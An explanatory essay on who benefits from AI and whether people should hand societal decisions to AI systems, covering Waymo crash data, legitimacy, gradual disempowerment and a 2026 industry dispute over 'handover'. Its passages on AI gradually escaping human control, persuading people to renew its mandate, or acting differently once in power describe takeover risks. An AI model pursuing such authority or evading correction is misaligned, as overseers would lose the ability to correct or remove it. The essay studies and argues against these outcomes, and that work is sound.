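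London's Metropolitan Police has published unusually detailed figures on its use of AI for surveillance. In the year to September 2025, its cameras scanned about 3.1 million faces in public places, and officers made 962 arrests after alerts. The force counted ten false alerts, so by its own figures the system rarely picks out the wrong person. But the police scanned more than 3,000 faces for each arrest, and nearly all belonged to people they had no reason to look for.

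American police forces have published much less. By January 2025, *The Washington Post* had identified at least eight wrongful arrests after facial recognition matches. Many forces don't reveal when they have used the technology, so there may be more, and the count is little help in estimating how often such arrests happen.

Records of AI incidents have a similar weakness. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm and near misses, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. They range from faked videos to accidents with driverless cars. The 55 per cent rise is worrying, but ChatGPT messages increased almost sixfold in the year to June 2025, so each use has not necessarily become more dangerous. Journalists also notice some harms, such as crashes, far more readily than others, such as software wrongly refusing a benefit to someone who may never find out why.

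### Who will control the next uses

OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX plan to spend between $100 billion and $500 billion on American data centres by 2029, in a project called Stargate. China has announced a $138 billion state fund for AI and other advanced technology. These commitments leave open whether the computers will serve patients, advertisers or soldiers, but the owners will have a large say in that decision.

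A company that has to repay its investors will tend to sell computing power to whoever pays most. Sales work, such as finding potential customers and drafting unsolicited emails, at least doubled its share of Claude's API traffic between November 2025 and February 2026. If two rival firms both send ten times as many emails, they may each win about as many customers as before, while recipients get more spam.

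Control is also concentrated geographically. Companies in the United States received 83 per cent of private AI investment in 2025, although the figure leaves out much of what the Chinese government spends. A hospital in Kenya that cannot afford the computers to run an open model depends on chatbots whose terms a foreign company can change.

Governments depend on suppliers as well. Contractors had helped to develop 72 per cent of the federal AI uses that were in operation and for which agencies disclosed the origin. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed that a supplier may refuse a use it considers harmful, and that a government may punish it for refusing. Both sides could claim to be defending the public, but neither had asked the public about the two disputed uses.

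### Two readings of the same figures

An optimist can point out that most people use AI to learn, write or solve problems, often without paying. Large investments in general-purpose computing could eventually help everyone, as military spending on satellite navigation did. An optimist would also expect many of the government's 1,919 planned and pilot AI uses to become useful services.

A critic can reply that satellite navigation became a public good because the American government chose to open it to everyone. Nobody has made that choice for the most capable AI models, which companies own. The critic would add that people who gain from AI usually chose to use it, while people it wrongly identifies or denies a benefit usually did not.

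The optimist has the stronger case on the number of uses, because ordinary chatbot requests vastly outnumber known cases of fraud or wrongful arrest, but the critic is more persuasive on accountability, since most agencies have not shown how people can appeal. Counting uses can also hide serious harm. If 97 uses each benefit someone by €10 and three each cost someone €500, then 97 per cent of the uses are beneficial, but the 100 uses together leave people €530 worse off.

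Researchers can count cancers found, money stolen, faces scanned and appeals granted, and governments could make this easier by publishing the results of their AI uses as well as lists of them. Better data would settle some disputes, such as whether Copilot helps officials serve more people. It can't determine how many arrests justify scanning three million faces, or whether stricter immigration enforcement is a benefit. Those answers depend on how much people value privacy, security and fairness, and on whose losses they are willing to accept.

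## Should people hand decisions to AI that judges better?

Voters, parliaments and courts now decide whose losses a society will accept. Some people who build AI think it will eventually judge such questions better than people do, and that people should then let it decide. This handover would be a lasting transfer of authority, which goes much further than delegating a task.

### The argument for handover

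The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI will come to judge better than people, even on society's most important decisions.
2. Worse decisions cost lives.
3. Nothing about who makes a decision matters enough to justify losing those lives.
4. So once AI judges better, it is wrong to keep important decisions in human hands.

The first premise is a forecast. AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, but none of the models Epoch AI tested in November 2026 met its standard for employees on any task.

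Supporters tend to leave the third premise unstated. According to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, a report for Axios, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others think it would be irrational, and perhaps unethical, for people to keep control once AI had proved better than they are at curing diseases or preventing disasters. Amodei rejects the idea that he wants people to surrender their free will to AI.

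Without the third premise, the conclusion doesn't follow. A surgeon may know better than a patient whether an operation would save the patient's life, but most countries let a competent adult refuse it. Anyone who agrees with that rule thinks it can matter who decides, even when a life is at stake.

Still, people who oppose handing decisions to AI have to explain why human control is worth keeping when AI would prevent more harm. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If AI drivers could prevent 80 per cent of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to about 32,000 avoidable deaths, and a general preference for human control would be a weak reason to accept them.

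### Waymo's crash record

Supporters cite self-driving cars because AI already makes life-and-death decisions on the road and people can count the results. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares its crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in those areas, regardless of fault.

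| Type of crash | Average human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 435 | About 78 | 82% |

Waymo publishes the percentages and the differences (55 and 357 fewer crashes), and we can calculate the approximate totals from these. Three serious crashes is a small number, and there could easily have been one or eight by chance, so the true reduction is probably between 85 and 99 per cent.

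The result has been stable. Waymo (2026) reported a 94 per cent reduction in serious crashes over 220 million miles to the end of March. An earlier paper, accepted by the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covered 56.7 million miles and, according to Waymo, found 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists.

These are the company's own figures, and some safety advocates consider its data incomplete, as Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*. The distance is also too short for a useful comparison of deaths, since we would expect only about three at the American average of roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles. But dozens of serious crashes would have to be missing from the data to close the gap, so AI very probably drives more safely than people in these cities.

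### How governing differs from driving

A Waymo passenger chooses where to go, and the AI system works out how to get there without a crash. Nearly everyone agrees that crashes are bad. Governments have to choose goals as well as how to reach them, and people disagree about the goals, such as whether to spend more on pensions or on schools.

Waymo can also count its crashes soon after they happen and compare them with human drivers' crashes on the same streets. A country that adopts an AI system's pension plan may wait thirty years to see the full effects, and it can't observe what would have happened under the old plan. Bad decisions can look good in the meantime. Broughel (2026) warns in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* that AI may give government agencies better-looking justifications rather than better decisions, unless reforms make agencies accountable for results.

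People can also take driving back from AI. In October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Residents could still use taxis, buses and their own cars. By contrast, a country that had let AI run its ministries for twenty years might have nobody left who knew how to run them.

Waymo's record supports delegating work to AI when people agree on the goals, can measure the results and can reverse course. Governments do plenty of this kind of work, such as timing traffic lights and predicting floods. The record gives little support for letting AI decide whether a city should ban cars.

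### Legitimacy and disagreement

Reliably better judgment would not give an AI system the right to rule. The philosopher David Estlund calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to infer that whoever knows best should be in charge. Amodei similarly argued that people should not give up "legitimacy or self-determination" to gain efficiency or security, in a post quoted by Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He added that the case against autocracy applies word for word to government by AI, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026).

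Accountability is part of legitimacy. Walton, in *The Decision No One Authored*, argues that someone must be able to answer for a decision, whether or not the machine is right. Voters can demand reasons from a minister who closes a hospital, and remove her if they dislike the answer. An AI system could give reasons too, perhaps better ones, but once people had handed decisions over to it, nobody could remove it.

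Supporters of a handover can reply that voters might approve it in a referendum. A vote would make it more legitimate than a handover arranged by companies, but today's voters would be deciding for people not yet born, who could never reverse the choice. The journalist Garrison Lovely thinks even the effort to build machines that replace people lacks consent: "No one voted for this, nor would they if given the chance" (*Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, 2026).

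Disagreement about values creates a different problem, because people may not agree on what "better judgement" means. For example, a town might be able to afford a clinic, a school or a tax cut, and have three equally large groups of voters.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older residents | Clinic | School | Tax cut |
| Parents | School | Tax cut | Clinic |
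| Business owners | Tax cut | Clinic | School |

An AI system that knew everyone's wishes perfectly would still need a rule for choosing between them, and different rules favour different groups. In a town deciding between a clinic, a school and a tax cut, two-thirds of voters might prefer the clinic to the school, two-thirds the school to the tax cut, and two-thirds the tax cut to the clinic. Whatever the town chose, a majority would rather have something else. The AI might find a compromise that nobody had thought of, such as a school with a small clinic inside, but it could do that as an adviser.

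### Trust without a second chance

Before handing decisions to AI, people would have to confirm that it judges better than they do on questions where, by assumption, their own judgement is worse. They can do this in chess, where the better player wins, and in mathematics, where the program Lean can check a proof, but no similar check exists for a constitution.

A long record of good decisions would help, but it could not rule out rare disasters. If an AI system makes N decisions without a disaster, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its disaster rate is below about 3/N. After 1,000 good decisions, the rate could still be 0.3 per cent, since (1 − 0.003)^1000 is about 0.05. At that rate, a government that made 500 such decisions a year would average 1.5 disasters a year. The calculation also assumes that the system will behave the same way once it has power, which no test beforehand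 can guarantee.

Developers admit that they have trouble checking their models. Anthropic warned in its filing to go public that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify", as Kornbluh (2026) notes in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*. Companies list many unlikely risks in such filings, so the warning is not a prediction, but it is still a reason not to give a model permanent authority.

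How much these doubts matter depends on whether people can change their minds. Suppose a society governed by people is worth 100 points a year to its members. A trustworthy AI would raise this to 120, and an untrustworthy one would cut it to 0. If the AI has a 10 per cent chance of being untrustworthy, the expected totals over 50 years are as follows.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Expected total |
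|---|---|---|
| People keep authority | 50 × 100 | 5,000 |
| Permanent handover | 0.9 × 6,000 + 0.1 × 0 | 5,400 |
| AI governs, people can take over after one bad year | 0.9 × 6,000 + 0.1 × 4,900 | 5,890 |

A permanent handover scores 400 points higher than human government, and being able to end it adds another 490. A permanent handover becomes worse than human government once the chance of an untrustworthy AI exceeds one in six, while a revocable one stays better until that chance exceeds about 90 per cent.

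Supporters of handover can point out that people might make irreversible mistakes too, such as starting a nuclear war. That is a good reason to want better decisions, but it doesn't explain why people should give up the power to correct the AI.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose authority without choosing to hand it over. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that small improvements in AI could weaken human influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden takeover. Voting and consumer choice may have less effect as AI replaces human work and thinking. People would also lose the influence that comes from institutions needing them.

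A government that depends on income tax needs its citizens to be healthy, educated and willing to work. If most of its revenue came from companies run by AI, it would lose less by neglecting them. Officials and soldiers can refuse an unjust order, but their refusal matters less if machines can do their jobs. Elections might continue throughout, with voters choosing among politicians who rely on AI systems to draft laws, forecast their effects and carry them out.

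In *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, Fortunato (2026) argues that individually rational decisions to delegate to AI can together separate people's formal authority from their effective control. A bank may delegate lending to cut costs, a ministry may delegate benefit claims to clear a backlog, and a court may delegate research to save time, without anyone intending to transfer authority over society.

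Once people hand decisions to AI, taking them back may become too difficult. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), co-written by Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, companies that keep human managers will fall behind, until replacing those managers seems inevitable. The paper also predicts that essential services will depend on AI so heavily that nobody can remove it without risking collapse. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) says people may also lose the ability to think critically and make decisions for themselves.

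The process could begin while people are still doing the work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people working alone will compete first with human-AI teams and later with AI alone. If these teams win because they are efficient, but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want even with a person involved in all of it.

One objection to these accounts is that dependence alone does not disempower people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the goals, the rules and who has authority. They would be permanently disempowered only if they lost both meaningful influence and any realistic means of regaining it.

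*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that people won't challenge the AI systems that make decisions for them. People do resist some effects of AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that Castro cites, 57 per cent of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community. But it is harder to protest against many small, unannounced decisions than against a building.

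The columnist Ezra Klein has asked whether people would press a button that made them richer but left them barely able to understand their world. Fondacaro (2026), in *Would I Press the AI Button?*, replies that most people already rely on things that others understand better. This is true of medicine and aircraft, but doctors and engineers are also citizens who need wages and can go to prison, so they share most people's interest in a society that works for people.

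Gradual disempowerment is plausible, and some of its early steps are already visible in banks and software firms. There is much less evidence for the later steps, in which people would want to take decisions back but be unable to.

### The dispute of November 2026

The argument about handing decisions to AI became public in October 2026, when Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard. He described a "silent consensus" in the AI industry that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. He said people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they agree it is good. "I despise the silent consensus," he added, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

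Ball (2026) adapted the lecture as *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that OpenAI published on 18 November as his personal view. The outcome he objects to is close to the one Licklider expected after his long interim. Ball's main evidence against it is that people who believed in it five or ten years ago would, he argued, have expected AI as capable as today's to cause far more unemployment. This is a fair point about their timing, but slow displacement can still be permanent. Ball accepted that he could be wrong, and said that if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human competitors, many of liberalism's basic principles might have to "go out the window".

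Two other executives made similar statements that month, though neither named Anthropic. Wang wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" and said he wanted people to have "agency over the future".

On 25 November, Mills reported that Anthropic executives were pushing back against a common view inside the company. Citing people familiar with internal discussions, she wrote that a consensus had formed among "some employees" that people eventually will, and in many cases should, safely transfer authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. She also described an old company slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that included the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains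 Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Mills also quoted Amodei's earlier remarks. In February, Amodei had said that people would really want AI to take over "life-critical, safety-critical cases". But he also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions. In a 2024 essay, he had imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward, perhaps based on human values.

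Amodei replied the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He said that legitimate democratic processes should govern the technology, and distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it do a particular task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks. Axios stood by its report.

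Most of those remarks fit Amodei's distinction, since safety-critical work can consist of particular tasks. The economy described in his essay fits less well, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, although he offered it only as one possibility. Commentators disagree about whether he is sincere. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, says the denial matches Amodei's other public statements (*Being Against Handoverism*, 2026). Williams does not believe the denial, citing Amodei's writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders (*Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, 2026).

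The distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but it does not prevent gradual disempowerment. An AI system that scores one loan application is completing a task, but a system that scores every application in a country largely decides who can borrow there, even if parliament never gave it that authority.

Amodei sees a danger in recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, and wants limits on it. Anthropic had already said that it would be unsafe to let Claude build its successor without substantial human supervision. Yet by September, Claude was writing over 90 per cent of the company's code, according to The Straits Times.

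He also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", because they praise human control while selling much the same products. He has a point, since OpenAI also builds agents that work with little supervision. In public, Amodei, Altman and Wang all reject a handover. They haven't agreed on which decisions people must keep, and their companies compete to sell systems that make more decisions.

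### Teslo's criticism

The writer Ruxandra Teslo thinks the AI industry's hopeful visions deserve as much scrutiny as its frightening ones. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who expected an AI to rule humanity permanently. He told her he would have preferred a different outcome, but he could see no other once superintelligence arrived, and he feared extinction more.

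Teslo objects that "it is difficult to see what democracy would mean in such a world". She also asks where most of humanity would give its consent, and how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent. She quotes the essayist Scott Alexander, who would prefer to let a godlike AI "choose its own direction for itself and for humanity" once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. His condition assumes that people can verify alignment, which Teslo doubts.

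According to Williams, Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports a handover. The estimate is much weaker evidence than a survey, and it may include people who only expect a handover, like the employee she met.

### Arrangements between human rule and handover

One alternative is for AI systems to advise while people or their representatives vote. Voters would settle disagreements about values and could consult several competing advisers. The danger is that voters would approve rules they hadn't properly examined. If AI drafted 5,000 rules a year and a parliament had 1,200 hours to consider them, each would get about 14 minutes. Parliament could instead vote on the goals and limits, then examine a sample of the rules in detail.

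Such votes could survive competition in most lawmaking, because a pension law can wait a month for a debate. They would be harder to keep in companies, where a board that debates every proposal may lose customers to a rival that lets its AI decide. They would probably fail first in network defence, where a delay of minutes matters.

Governments could also limit delegation by field. They might let AI drive cars and design drugs but reserve criminal sentences, declarations of war and changes to the constitution for people. A ban on AI judges could last because courts in different countries don't compete with each other. Limits on weapons are harder to keep. Amodei has argued that fully autonomous weapons may eventually be needed to defend democracy if adversaries deploy them first, so he would drop that limit once a rival had crossed it. Limits on delegating AI research face similar pressure,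 because whoever lets AI build the next model may get it sooner.

Fields also overlap. An AI system that only sets hospital budgets will influence which patients get treatment, even if doctors keep every medical decision.

A third possibility is revocable authority, in which AI decides but its mandate expires unless people renew it. Renewal is only a legal formality unless people can do without the system. Suppose a public service costs €100 million a year with human staff and €20 million with AI. Keeping a quarter of the staff working to keep their skills up would add €25 million, bringing the total to €45 million, less than half the original cost. The government could switch the AI off in one region for a week each year to see whether the staff could cope.

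A public agency could afford this, but a company might not if its rival saved the €25 million. Regulators could solve that problem within a country by requiring every company to keep a reserve, much as they require banks to hold capital. Nobody could impose the same rule on rival states. A very capable AI might also persuade people to renew its mandate when they shouldn't, so even if people can revoke its authority, they still need to know whether to trust it.

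Mowshowitz thinks the known alternatives to handing decisions to AI are either worse or too unstable to last. The only better plan he knows is "to not build superintelligent AIs in the first place". Boaz Barak proposes keeping people in control by using trustworthy AI to monitor and contain other AI. Mowshowitz replies that this would require a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak has no good way to set one.

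This judgement seems too pessimistic for today's AI, since courts and parliaments can keep people in charge without giving up much. It is more convincing for superintelligence, because human judges would be a weak safeguard if AI systems ran the economy and could persuade voters of almost anything.

Competition could also undermine a decision not to build superintelligence, because a country that stopped alone might fall behind one that continued. But inspectors could check compliance more easily, since large data centres are easier to detect than people approving AI decisions without reviewing them. Stopping would also mean giving up any cures that only a superintelligence could find, though less capable AI could still save some lives by making better decisions. Waymo's cars, for example, already avoid most serious crashes.
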